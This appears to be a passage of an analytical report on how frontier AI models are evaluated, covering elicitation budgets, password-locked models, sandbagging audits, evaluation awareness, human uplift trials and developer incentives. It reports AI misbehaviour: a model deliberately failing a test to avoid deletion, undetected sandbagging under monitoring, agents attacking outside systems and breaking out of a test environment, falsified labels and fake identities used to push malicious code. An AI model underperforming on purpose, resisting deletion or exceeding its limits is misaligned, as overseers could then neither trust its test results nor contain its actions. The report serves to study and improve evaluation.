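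Other results from the same programme show that the effect can be large. According to The Decoder, about 8% of the cyber tasks took models more than ten million tokens to solve. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million, so an evaluator who set a limit of ten million would have recorded a failure for every model, including those that could take over the whole network.

AISI also found that the number of tokens a model needs for a task grows faster than the time a human expert would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions and a one-week task billions. Going from one minute to one hour makes the task 60 times longer but requires roughly 1,000 times as many tokens. A fixed token limit therefore excludes the longest tasks first, which are often the most important for safety.

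McFadyen and colleagues divided progress between generations of models into three parts: solving new tasks, solving the same tasks more reliably, and using fewer tokens. They counted a task as solved only if a model succeeded in at least two independent runs, which excludes most lucky successes. Newer models improved mainly by solving more tasks and solving them more reliably, and the largest gains were often on hard tasks. They used fewer tokens on only some benchmarks. A test that keeps the same budget every year may therefore miss more and more of what new models can do.

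AISI used one simple harness for the main experiment and describes its results as a conservative lower bound. A harness designed for a particular task might reveal more.

### More attempts, and knowing which one worked

In the study, models could also submit answers repeatedly within a run. In one condition, the model was told whether each answer was correct, and in the other it was told only that the answer had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised the share of questions answered correctly at least once from about a quarter to about a half with feedback (25.2 points) and to about a third without it (9.3 points).

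The right test condition depends on the danger. A hacker learns immediately whether an attack has given them access, so a cyber test with feedback is realistic. A novice following a model's advice on a laboratory procedure may not find out for weeks whether it was right, and may never learn which step was wrong. A test that counts the best of many answers would overstate how much help that person gets. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last answer in runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

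An evaluator can also divide the token budget between several separate runs. On Humanity's Last Exam, models solved 41.7% of questions in one long run and 60.6% in at least one of ten shorter runs with the same total number of tokens. On FrontierMath, the score rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newer models did worse with ten short runs than with a single long run. No single way of using the budget gets the best performance from every model, so an evaluator who has tried only one should expect to have missed some ability.

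### Expert help and special access

Astra succeeded against hardened targets when working with OpenAI's experts but did not in Irregular's tests. This suggests that expert help matters, though other conditions also differed. OpenAI has not published a comparison of Astra attacking the same target with and without an expert, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Astra doesn't need an expert for everything. In the test that OpenAI built from newer V8 flaws, the model also found two flaws that nobody had reported and used them in an attack. OpenAI says its results reflect "Daybreak Blue" access, a configuration for approved security users, rather than the default version. An ordinary user would therefore get less from Astra than these scores suggest, unless they jailbroke it or obtained that access under false pretences.

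### Experiments in which the true ability is known

Comparisons between harnesses or budgets can show that a test missed some ability, but not how much remains hidden. If the best known method gets a model to 60%, a better one might get it to 90%. Researchers can avoid this problem by creating the gap themselves. They train a model to do badly at a task unless the prompt contains a password, and then try to recover the ability without the password. The model's score with the password gives them the right answer:

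share of the gap recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with the password − locked score)

Suppose a model scores 20% without the password and 70% with it. If better prompts raise the score without the password to 45%, they have recovered half of the gap.

Greenblatt and colleagues introduced this design in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They found that further training on only a few high-quality examples of the task was often enough to recover the full ability. Training on one hidden ability could also bring back others, including some locked with different passwords. When the researchers had no examples and could only score the model's attempts, reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) still often worked, though less reliably.

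The need for good examples could become a serious limitation. If a model can do something that no human can, nobody can write the examples, and evaluators have to rely on the less dependable method.

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues repeated the exercise with models they had made harder to unlock. They compared prompting, further training and steering (altering a model's internal activity while it works). On multiple-choice questions, good prompts recovered the hidden ability, but steering did not. On coding tasks, only further training recovered the ability of the more resistant models. Many of the written tests for biological risk are multiple-choice, while cyber tests require a model to act over many steps, so prompting alone may be less reliable in the cyber tests.

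In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), UK AISI then tested whether evaluators could detect models that underperform on purpose, or sandbag. One team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged, and a second team could not reliably tell which ones. Further training consistently brought out the sandbagging models' full ability, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement after training does not prove that a model was sandbagging. An evaluator who only wants to know what the model can do may not need that proof, because a high score after training shows the ability whatever caused the earlier low score.

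All three studies support further training as the best available method of elicitation. They are weaker evidence of how often it would work on a gap that researchers didn't create. Researchers create an artificial gap with a limited amount of extra training, so further training may undo it easily. They also know which task to examine and that the model has the ability. In an ordinary test, an evaluator may not think of the right task, or may give up because they can't tell a hidden ability from a missing one.

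Natural gaps can also have quite different causes. Astra lacked software that would have helped it when it scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, and it was not concealing anything. Training it on a few good examples might not have made up for the missing software. The password experiments are most relevant to sandbagging and to abilities that safety training has suppressed. They are little help in estimating how much a better harness or a larger budget would add.

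### Training a model towards the worst case

Further training matters most before a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then train the model. In August 2025, before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to imitate a malicious user by training the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cyber security. It reported the results in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. The biology training used tasks related to creating a threat and let the model browse the web, while the cyber security training used capture-the-flag puzzles.

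Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its High threshold in both fields. OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models and found that it might slightly increase the biological capability already available, but did not substantially advance it. These results contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

The study suited the decision better than an ordinary capability test would have. It tested the model that attackers could make as well as the one OpenAI planned to publish. It also compared gpt-oss with a danger threshold and with what people could already get elsewhere, which addressed both ways a model can be harmless. OpenAI had skilled staff and plenty of computing power, so most attackers at the time would probably have struggled to do better.

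But the result shows only that testers found no danger using the methods of 2025, which attackers can improve on. The comparison with o3 also relies on an earlier judgement of o3 that was itself based on capability tests. If those tests had missed something, a model weaker than o3 could still have been dangerous. AISI had also already found that capture-the-flag puzzles are a poor substitute for attacks on real networks.

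### How evaluators detect evaluation awareness

In all of these experiments, the evaluator assumes that the model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. That assumption may not hold if the model recognizes that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. The simplest way to detect this awareness is to read the reasoning a model writes before it acts and count how often that reasoning mentions a test.

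OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' past work, gave Astra each conversation up to a certain point, and let it continue with simulated tools. Astra's reasoning showed signs of awareness of being tested at a rate of 9.6%, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol in the same simulation. The rate in the real sessions, which involved a mix of models, was 0.76%. Apollo Research tested Astra in six environments designed to provoke deception or sabotage, and found awareness in 41.1% of runs at a very high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. GPT-5.5's rate at the very high setting was 27.7%. Astra's rate was much lower in OpenAI's test than in Apollo's partly because a continuation of real work is harder to recognise as a test than an invented scenario.

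The trend continued with GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI reported, in a passage that thezvi quotes, that this model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. The passage gives no rate, so it can't show whether the increase was large. Thezvi infers that later Astra models will always be aware of tests unless OpenAI changes course, but that goes well beyond this evidence.

Counting how often a model mentions being tested can also mislead, because a model may recognise a test without saying so. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* cites UK AISI's results for Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. An evaluator who relied on disclosures would have concluded that awareness was falling when it was rising. Evaluators also need to know how often the model mistakes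 real use for a test, because a model that called everything a test would correctly identify 100% of tests.

Researchers with access to a model's internals can look there for awareness of being tested. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that Anthropic found internal patterns associated with fake or suspicious content, which had grown stronger during training. When the company suppressed these patterns, the model mentioned tests much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. This is stronger evidence than a count of mentions, because changing the patterns changed the behaviour. Even with the patterns suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so awareness explained only part of its improvement.

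Evaluators can also measure how realistic a test is without asking the model under test. OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 Sol pairs of work sessions, one real and one from OpenAI's simulation of Astra, and asked it to pick the real one. It chose the simulated session 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from a judge that could not tell them apart, so the simulation was quite convincing, though not perfect.

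### Why awareness threatens tests of behaviour more directly

A propensity evaluation is meant to show what a model does when it believes the situation is real. If the model knows it is being tested, its behaviour may differ, even if it has no plan to deceive anyone. Anthropic suspected that recognising a test simply made Sonnet 4.5 pay more attention to its ethical principles.

In Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. The difference is far too large to be chance, but it may come from better training, from Astra's awareness of the test or from both. Apollo had three days to run its tests. It concluded that Astra showed so much awareness of being tested that its low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence about how it would behave elsewhere.

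One way to check whether awareness of being tested explains a result is to compare only runs without signs of it. OpenAI did this with its simulated coding tasks, where Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. In tasks where neither model mentioned a test, the reduction was 57%. Expressed awareness therefore doesn't explain Astra's better behaviour in this test, although awareness that the models did not express still could.

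Awareness can also produce false alarms, since a model may do something harmful in a test only because it believes nothing is real. UK AISI gave Astra difficult cyber challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that the environment was simulated, the result would be much weaker evidence of danger. But a model that attacks whenever it believes it is in a simulation is dangerous if that belief is sometimes wrong, and AISI points to earlier incidents in which other developers' models wrongly described parts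 of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their limits.

### When a model has a reason to underperform

A model's awareness that it is being tested makes the result of a capability evaluation misleading only if the model also has a reason to do badly and acts on it. Students know when they are taking an exam, and their results still show what they can do.

In a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo, which O'Brien describes, the model o3 found a note during a chemistry test stating that high-scoring models would be deleted. It worked out the correct answers and then deliberately failed the test, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. Because the researchers had planted the note, the experiment shows that a model can respond to such an incentive but not how often one arises in practice. Most tests contain no such note, but training could still give a model a similar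 reason to underperform, for example by teaching it that developers restrict models with dangerous abilities.

OpenAI's own sandbagging tests have the same limitation. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra underperformed undetected when the company pushed it to evade monitoring, so the tests don't show whether it would do so on its own. But the result does mean that failing to detect sandbagging is weak evidence that none took place.

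The biological tests of GPT-6.2 Astra show how hard it is in practice to tell whether a test has missed some of a model's ability. According to thezvi, the model scored slightly lower than GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's tests for High capability and a little higher on those for Critical capability. Among outside evaluators, Sequitur Research found large improvements, SecureBio found both gains and losses, and two experts thought the model was weak at coming up with threats. Thezvi's best explanation is that the model recognised the tests and was less inclined to do well.

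Sandbagging could explain the lower scores, but there are more ordinary explanations. OpenAI had adjusted the model's refusals for high-risk requests, and more refusals would lower its scores on any test that used the adjusted version. Small falls can also come from chance, and different tests of biology measure different skills. If the model was sandbagging, OpenAI would also have to explain why it did so well on Sequitur's tests. OpenAI could get better evidence by training the model further on the tests where its scores fell. If its score rose far above GPT-6 Astra's after the same training, OpenAI would know the original result was too low, though it still might not know why.

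### How much elicitation is enough

A developer could object that elicitation has no natural stopping point. If evaluators can blame any failure by the model on a weak harness or too small a budget, no result can show that it lacks a dangerous ability, and a government could keep demanding more tests indefinitely.

The proposed response is to match the resources of a named attacker and add a margin. McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators justify the budget, attempts and feedback they choose by the kind of actor the test is meant to represent. Results show what almost anyone could achieve if the budget is small, or what a well-funded group could achieve if it is large. The margin allows for cheaper computing and better harnesses after the test, and its size depends on the decision.

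For example, an evaluator might choose a criminal group with $10,000 to spend on attacking a network like Zero Energy, where a run by GPT-6 Astra had a median cost of $429. The group could afford about 23 runs. If a weaker model costs the same per run and fails all 23, the evaluator has simulated only one attack by one such group. To show with 95% confidence that such a group would succeed less than 5% of the time, the evaluator would need about 1,340 runs with no successes, assuming the runs are independent, at a cost of roughly $580,000. Doubling the attacker's budget as a margin would about double that cost. This is a lot of money for a test, but a large developer could afford it.

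The calculation covers money and attempts but not skill, so the evaluator would also have to give the model the kind of human help the group could provide. The calculation is harder to apply when a developer publishes a model's weights, because a list of attackers' present resources doesn't cover what they might have in five years.

Matching an attacker's resources does not solve sandbagging either. A model that holds back because it recognises a test might work normally for a criminal with the same budget and harness. The evaluator would also have to train the model on the task, which an outside tester can do only if the developer provides enough access.

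## Human trials and records after release: whether test results predict real effects

An evaluator who matches an attacker's budget and harness still learns only what the model does in a test. Randomised trials come closer to measuring real effects, because researchers give the model to some people but not others and compare how well the two groups do. Researchers can also compare evaluators' findings with what the models did once people were using them.

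### A trial with 153 novices

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a non-profit that studies AI in biology, ran the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices in a physical laboratory. The results appeared in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues). The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, so refusals were less likely to hide an effect.

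Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The core series of tasks was growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus, which together model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff judged the samples without knowing which group each came from.

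Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 who had the internet but no AI (6.6%). Results on individual tasks and steps mostly favoured AI. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference in cell culture was statistically significant (79.7% against 62.5%). But this was one of many comparisons, and excluding people who dropped out can make the two groups less alike.

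Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the statistical model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true figure lies in that range, which runs from a drop of about a quarter in the chance of success to more than a doubling. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance.

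### What the trial rules out

The trial can't show that AI makes no difference, because too few people finished. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group to complete the core sequence, but only 6.6% did. As a result, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion, which would have raised the rate to about 12%.

It does rule out a very large effect. For four successes in 77, the exact 95% interval for the true completion rate runs from about 1% to 13%. Most experts had expected far more. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people who had not yet learned the results, including 30 "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions.

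| Group | Median forecast, internet only | Median forecast, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents, including biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Every forecast for the AI group was above 13%. The virologists, who knew the work best, were the furthest off, though only 17 of them took part. They overestimated both the novices and the models.

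In a piece for METR (2026), one of the trial's co-authors gave a gain of 15 percentage points as an example of a future result with clearer policy implications. The trial's data are compatible with a gain of about six points but not with one of 15. A decision-maker in 2025 could therefore have concluded that these models did not turn many novices into competent virus-makers within eight weeks, but the trial does not show that the models helped no one.

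The trial also left out parts of the real task, which made the work easier. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the steps separately, with simplified DNA assembly. But a determined person could take longer than eight weeks, ask other people for help and study at home, all of which the trial's rules prohibited.

### High scores on paper, small gains in the laboratory

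Before the trial, OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. That score was a very poor predictor of how much the model would help a novice.

The gains are much larger when novices work at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Developers have also run trials, mostly with trained biologists, and these too scored written work. The table compares them with the laboratory trial.

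| Trial | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 (2024) | 50 PhD-level experts, 50 students | Written answers about creating a biological threat | With AI, accuracy rose by 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students; not significant |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | PhD-level experts | Written work on reconstructing a virus | Score with AI 1.97 times the score without |
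| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | 33 PhD-level biologists | Written plans for a catastrophic scenario | Average score 0.64 with AI, 0.37 without |
| Zhang and colleagues | Novices | Eight sets of computer-based biology tasks | 4.16 times as accurate with AI (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Laboratory work | 5.2% completed the sequence with AI, 6.6% without |

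The ratios in this table aren't directly comparable, as Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, warn about uplift studies in general. A ratio depends partly on how well people do without help. More than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, so even a perfect assistant could have raised success there by a factor of only 1.8. The core sequence left much more room for improvement. A 4.16-fold gain would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 27%, but the actual rate was far lower.

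A higher score in a developer's trial also doesn't mean that a plan would work. In the Mythos Preview trial, the experts' scores rose significantly, but the graders did not consider even the best plans fully viable. The result supports the claim that the model helps experts plan, but it doesn't show how many more experts would succeed. Help with planning matters more for experts because a trained person can carry out more of a plan than a novice can.

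Part of the gap between written tests and laboratory results comes from how novices use the models. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, novices with AI scored 28% on SecureBio's virology test, while the latest models scored 55% to 61% on their own. The novices had older models, which explains some of that difference. But a novice may also overrule a correct answer, or not know which details to supply. Experts write the test questions and include the relevant facts, whereas a novice in a laboratory has to notice that the cells look wrong and describe them to the model.

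In Active Site's trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, and people who used the models more did not do better at cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. Joe Torres, a co-author, told Hindustan Times that the models often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

Developers have started to build tests closer to this work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 tasks based on raw laboratory data, because images chosen for scientific papers may be tidier than what scientists usually see. Such a test may better predict a model's usefulness, but it still doesn't include the person who has to act on the model's advice.

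### Whether newer models would do better

Participants worked mainly with the models available in June 2025. GPT-5 came out on 7 August, about two weeks before the trial ended. Scores on the virology test have kept rising since then. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports a score of about 61% for that model, against an expert average of 21.6%. But the best score in the test's original study was 43.8%, already about twice the expert average, and scores like that had not translated into success in the laboratory. So a further rise on the same test is weak evidence that the laboratory result would now be different.

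The trial's records are more informative. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went through the AI group's chat transcripts and notebooks for the DNA assembly task. Participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list, which a good model should be able to do from the sequences alone. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people as choosing correctly, but only 12 of them assembled the DNA. This suggested that most people failed because they lacked practical skill.

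But many of the 56 had ordered several pieces, including wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt. Since 12 succeeded, the success rate at the practical stage may have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% calculated from all 56. If everyone who ordered materials had received correct advice and then succeeded at that higher rate, about 25 people would have finished the task instead of 12.

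That figure is probably too high, because the people who got past the bad advice may also have been better at the practical work. But it shows that the models' mistakes were part of the obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly worded questions better. If so, a repeat of the trial should find more uplift, at least on this task. Parry and colleagues' respondents were more cautious. After seeing the 2025 results, they expected 7% of an AI group to complete the core sequence in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030.

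Trials with novices may understate the help that a trained group with good equipment could get from AI. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can carry out multi-step biology tasks with software tools, and its leading models matched or exceeded human experts. In a real laboratory, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote and ran a protocol with which a robot assembled DNA. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that GPT-5 had made a common method of joining DNA 79 times as efficient. That figure compares the new protocol with the old one, so it doesn't measure uplift, which would require comparing scientists who had the model with scientists who didn't. Still, the o4-mini and GPT-5 results show that models' abilities can carry over to physical work when a competent person or robot does the handling.

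Chan and colleagues, in their September 2026 review, still relied on the 2025 trial for evidence from novices in a physical laboratory. A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory had only ten participants, too few to detect any but a very large effect. No large laboratory trial has shown whether the models of late 2026 help novices.

Trials lag behind releases because they are slow. According to METR, Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four leading models launched while it was running. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, 22 days before OpenAI released the model on 17 November, which was too little time for an eight-week trial.

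In METR's post, the co-author proposes running large trials of several models about twice a year to check the quicker written tests that developers run before every release. A developer would release a model based on the written tests, then tighten its safeguards if a later trial showed more uplift than expected. The co-author acknowledges that this works only for decisions that can be reversed. Publishing a model's weights cannot be reversed, so a bad trial result would come too late.

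### Break-ins that tests partly foresaw

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cyber evaluation, and Anthropic disclosed incidents from its own tests. These incidents make it possible to compare what evaluators had found in models with what models then did to real organisations.

Evaluators had already seen much of the ability involved. By the spring, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had each taken over UK AISI's simulated company network in some attempts, and Anthropic had reported that Mythos Preview could build attacks from previously unknown flaws in real software. The simulated network had no defenders, so AISI's results did not prove that the models could break into a real company. But these reports gave decision-makers good reason to consider it possible.

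Evaluators gave less warning about the behaviour. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated frequently in METR's June tests, which showed that it would break a test's rules to succeed, but not how likely OpenAI's agents were to leave the test and attack another company.

In May, METR had also published a broader report on the risks from leading models. According to thezvi's summary in *AI #169*, METR concluded that the models did not yet have the means, motive and opportunity to cause the biggest problems, but that this might not last much longer. Whether the July break-in contradicts that conclusion depends on what counts as one of the biggest problems. The agents clearly had the means and opportunity to cause a smaller one. Their opportunity came from a test environment that failed to contain them, and a test of the model does not measure how well its environment contains it.

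The cyber tests could not detect some kinds of behaviour. A simulated network without employees can't show whether a model will try to deceive people. CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly* reported in August that a model had created fake identities and tried to persuade real people to approve malicious code.

Warnings are easy to find after an incident, because evaluators publish so many results that some will resemble almost anything that happens, and people rarely go back to the warnings that came to nothing. OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol often went after forbidden targets also looks like a warning, but the company published it only in September. To show that an evaluation predicted an incident, the evaluator would need to have written down beforehand what kind of incident was likely, in what setting and how often. Parry and colleagues had their respondents do this for the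 laboratory trial, so we can measure how wrong they were.

With that reservation, the break-ins suggest that evaluators understated the danger, mainly because they had tested the models' abilities more thoroughly than the models' behaviour or the security of the test environments. The break-ins happened during tests, so they are weaker evidence of how often released models would do the same when ordinary customers use them.

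### Forecasts from simulated work

OpenAI has tried to forecast behaviour more directly by replaying its employees' past coding tasks with a new model before release. Because these are real tasks, the rate of misbehaviour should be closer to that in real use than it would be in an invented scenario.

In the simulation, the rate of serious flags was 53% lower for GPT-6 Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol. This amounts to a forecast that employees who switched to Astra would see about half as many serious problems on similar work. To check the forecast, OpenAI would have to apply the same monitor to real sessions with each model and see whether the drop was similar.

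One published figure allows a rough comparison with real use. GPT-5.6 Sol showed signs of suspecting a test in 2.8% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% for the mix of models in the real sessions. Unless the other models in that mix showed such signs much less often, the simulation nearly quadrupled the rate. A forecast of misbehaviour could be wrong by a similar factor, and would be too low if models behave better when they suspect a test.

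Past tasks also reflect what employees trusted the older models to do. People tend to give a more capable model longer assignments, more access and less supervision, so even a perfect simulation of the old tasks could understate the problems with the new ones.

Even a large simulation also can't rule out the very rare incidents that matter most. If a type of incident never occurred in the 54,218 tasks that OpenAI replayed with Astra, and the tasks were independent, the 95% upper bound on its rate would be about one in 18,000. A company that ran a million sessions could then still expect up to about 55 such incidents, and even one would be serious if it were a break-in at another company.

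Reports of individual incidents don't show whether the forecast was right either. In September, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Admits Six More Instances of AI Models Acting Deceptively* (2026), OpenAI disclosed six more cases of deceptive behaviour. To work out a rate and compare it with the forecast, a reader would need to know how many sessions OpenAI had searched and which model was responsible in each case.

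### Where nobody can tell

The record after release can't show whether evaluators were right about the most serious harms, because such harms are rare with or without AI. Parry and colleagues asked their respondents how likely a human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage was in 2028. The median answer was 0.3%, rising to 0.7% when respondents imagined a repeat trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. If those figures are right and the yearly risk stays the same, the chance of ten years without such an outbreak would be 97% at the lower risk and 93% at the higher one, so a decade without an outbreak would be almost no help in telling which risk was correct.

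Evaluators also change the outcome they are trying to predict. SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with OpenAI's biological filters switched off, refused only 2.1% of requests for help in evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of them. With the filters on, every version refused all the requests. If nobody misuses the released model in this way, the early finding may still have been correct, because the new refusals or the filters may have stopped people, or nobody may have tried.

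Misuse can go unrecorded. A developer sees only what people do on its own service, and its monitors miss some of that. When people download a model's weights and run it on their own computers, the developer can't see what they do with it. An attacker who is caught may have used several models and ordinary search engines, so investigators would have to work out whether the attack would have failed without a particular model. They would have no control group for comparison, as the randomised trial did.

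The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of data on how withheld models would have behaved after release. Suppose developers test 100 models, withhold the 20 that exceed a threshold and release the other 80, two of which go on to cause serious harm. The test missed those two, but nobody knows how many of the 20 withheld models were dangerous, because they never had a chance to cause harm. The record after release would be the same whether all 20 were dangerous or none were. In the first case, the test caught 20 of 22 dangerous models, or 91%. In the second, it missed both dangerous models and raised 20 false alarms.

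Medical researchers have the same problem when only patients who test positive get the more reliable follow-up test. They can solve it by also giving the follow-up to some patients who tested negative. The equivalent here would be to release some models that failed the test, but no responsible developer would do that if the feared harm were a pandemic.

Developers can still gather less direct evidence about models they withhold. A developer that withholds a model because of its behaviour, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, could let staff use it on isolated systems and count how often it tries to exceed its authority. If the concern is the model's abilities, the developer could wait until competitors release models that do equally well on the same tests, and then see what attackers do with them. Those models would have different safeguards, and defenders would have had time to prepare, so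 an absence of serious attacks would not prove that the concern was unfounded. Serious attacks would be stronger evidence that it was justified.

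## Incentives of developers and the outside evaluators they engage

Later events rarely show whether a test result was right, so decision-makers have to consider who produced it. Developers run most of the tests on their own models and choose most of the outside evaluators who check them. Both groups have reasons to prefer some results to others.

### Two motives that pull in opposite directions

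Developers lose money when they find dangerous abilities in their models. OpenAI, for example, has to put safeguards in place before it deploys a model rated High. Safeguards take staff time, block some harmless requests from paying customers and can delay a launch while competitors catch up. The potential losses are large because the companies are seeking trillion-dollar valuations in what could be major stock market listings, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.

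Developers also gain by showing that their models are powerful. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) called Astra the best model in the world for scientists. Warnings can do the same, because a company that calls its model too dangerous for general release is also claiming to be ahead. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* called the timing of one such warning "a little suspect". OpenAI's chief scientist had written about how hard Astra was to understand just as cheaper rivals were putting pressure on the company's prices.

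These motives affect different tests, so they don't cancel out. On a benchmark for a launch announcement, a higher score is always better for the developer. On a test for a dangerous ability, the most convenient score is an impressive one just below the level at which costly safeguards begin.

A developer may put more effort into elicitation on tests where it wants a high score, because it has less reason to look for improvements where a higher score would oblige it to delay a release. Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, for example, came from a setup that let the model keep its own reasoning from one move to the next, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

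### What would count as evidence of bias

Results are biased if they tend to differ from the truth in a direction that suits the tester. A motive for bias makes it more likely, but doesn't show that any particular result is wrong.

An outsider could check a developer's result for bias by testing the same model under similar conditions. SecureBio and OpenAI both tested GPT-6 Astra on virology this way and got nearly the same score, so there is no sign of bias in how OpenAI ran that test. An outsider could also compare the harness and budget a developer used for its launch benchmarks with those it used for its danger tests. If the developer consistently used a better harness for the benchmarks, that would be evidence of bias even if every published number were accurate.

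Another sign would be a cluster of scores just below the thresholds. Nobody has published enough scores with thresholds to check for this properly. Astra's four scores on OpenAI's tests for High biological capability were all at least 12 points from the threshold, two above and two below. A developer could also move a threshold after seeing a score, which outsiders can detect only if it published the threshold beforehand.

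Missing information is weaker evidence of a developer's motives, because an omission may come from carelessness or a wish to keep hazardous details private as well as from a wish to hide a bad result. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. Each report included some useful details that the other two left out, so each company could have disclosed more.

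### How developers arrive at a rating

Developers rate their models using judgment as well as test scores. OpenAI used five tests to judge whether GPT-6.2 Astra could speed up AI research. The model had to find out why past experiments had failed, write faster code for a chip, shorten the training of a small language model, improve a model that was already trained, and compete on machine-learning problems. OpenAI then determined that Astra met the High threshold for AI self-improvement and that the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol did not. Thezvi thought that the tests did not give a great picture on their own, but were good enough when combined with OpenAI employees' experience of using the models inside the company.

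Staff opinion matters more when tests are saturated. Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that the model had saturated most of the company's automated tests of AI research ability. Anthropic's judgement that the model remained below the next threshold rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought that, with better tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

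These employees used the model in their work, so they may have known its weaknesses better than any outsider. But they worked for a company that would have faced new obligations if they had answered differently, and colleagues tend to share assumptions. Even if the 16 were a random sample, up to about 17% of all staff could have disagreed (the one-sided 95% bound). Surveying more employees would reduce that uncertainty but would not remove any bias they shared. Anthropic could learn more about bias by putting the same question to experienced users at other companies, who have no stake in the answer.

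Developers sometimes use their own models as judges. OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge whether its simulations of coding work looked real. A model can read far more transcripts than a person, but it may share blind spots with a model that the same company trained in a similar way. People or a competitor's model could check a random sample of its judgements.

### Results that hurt the developer

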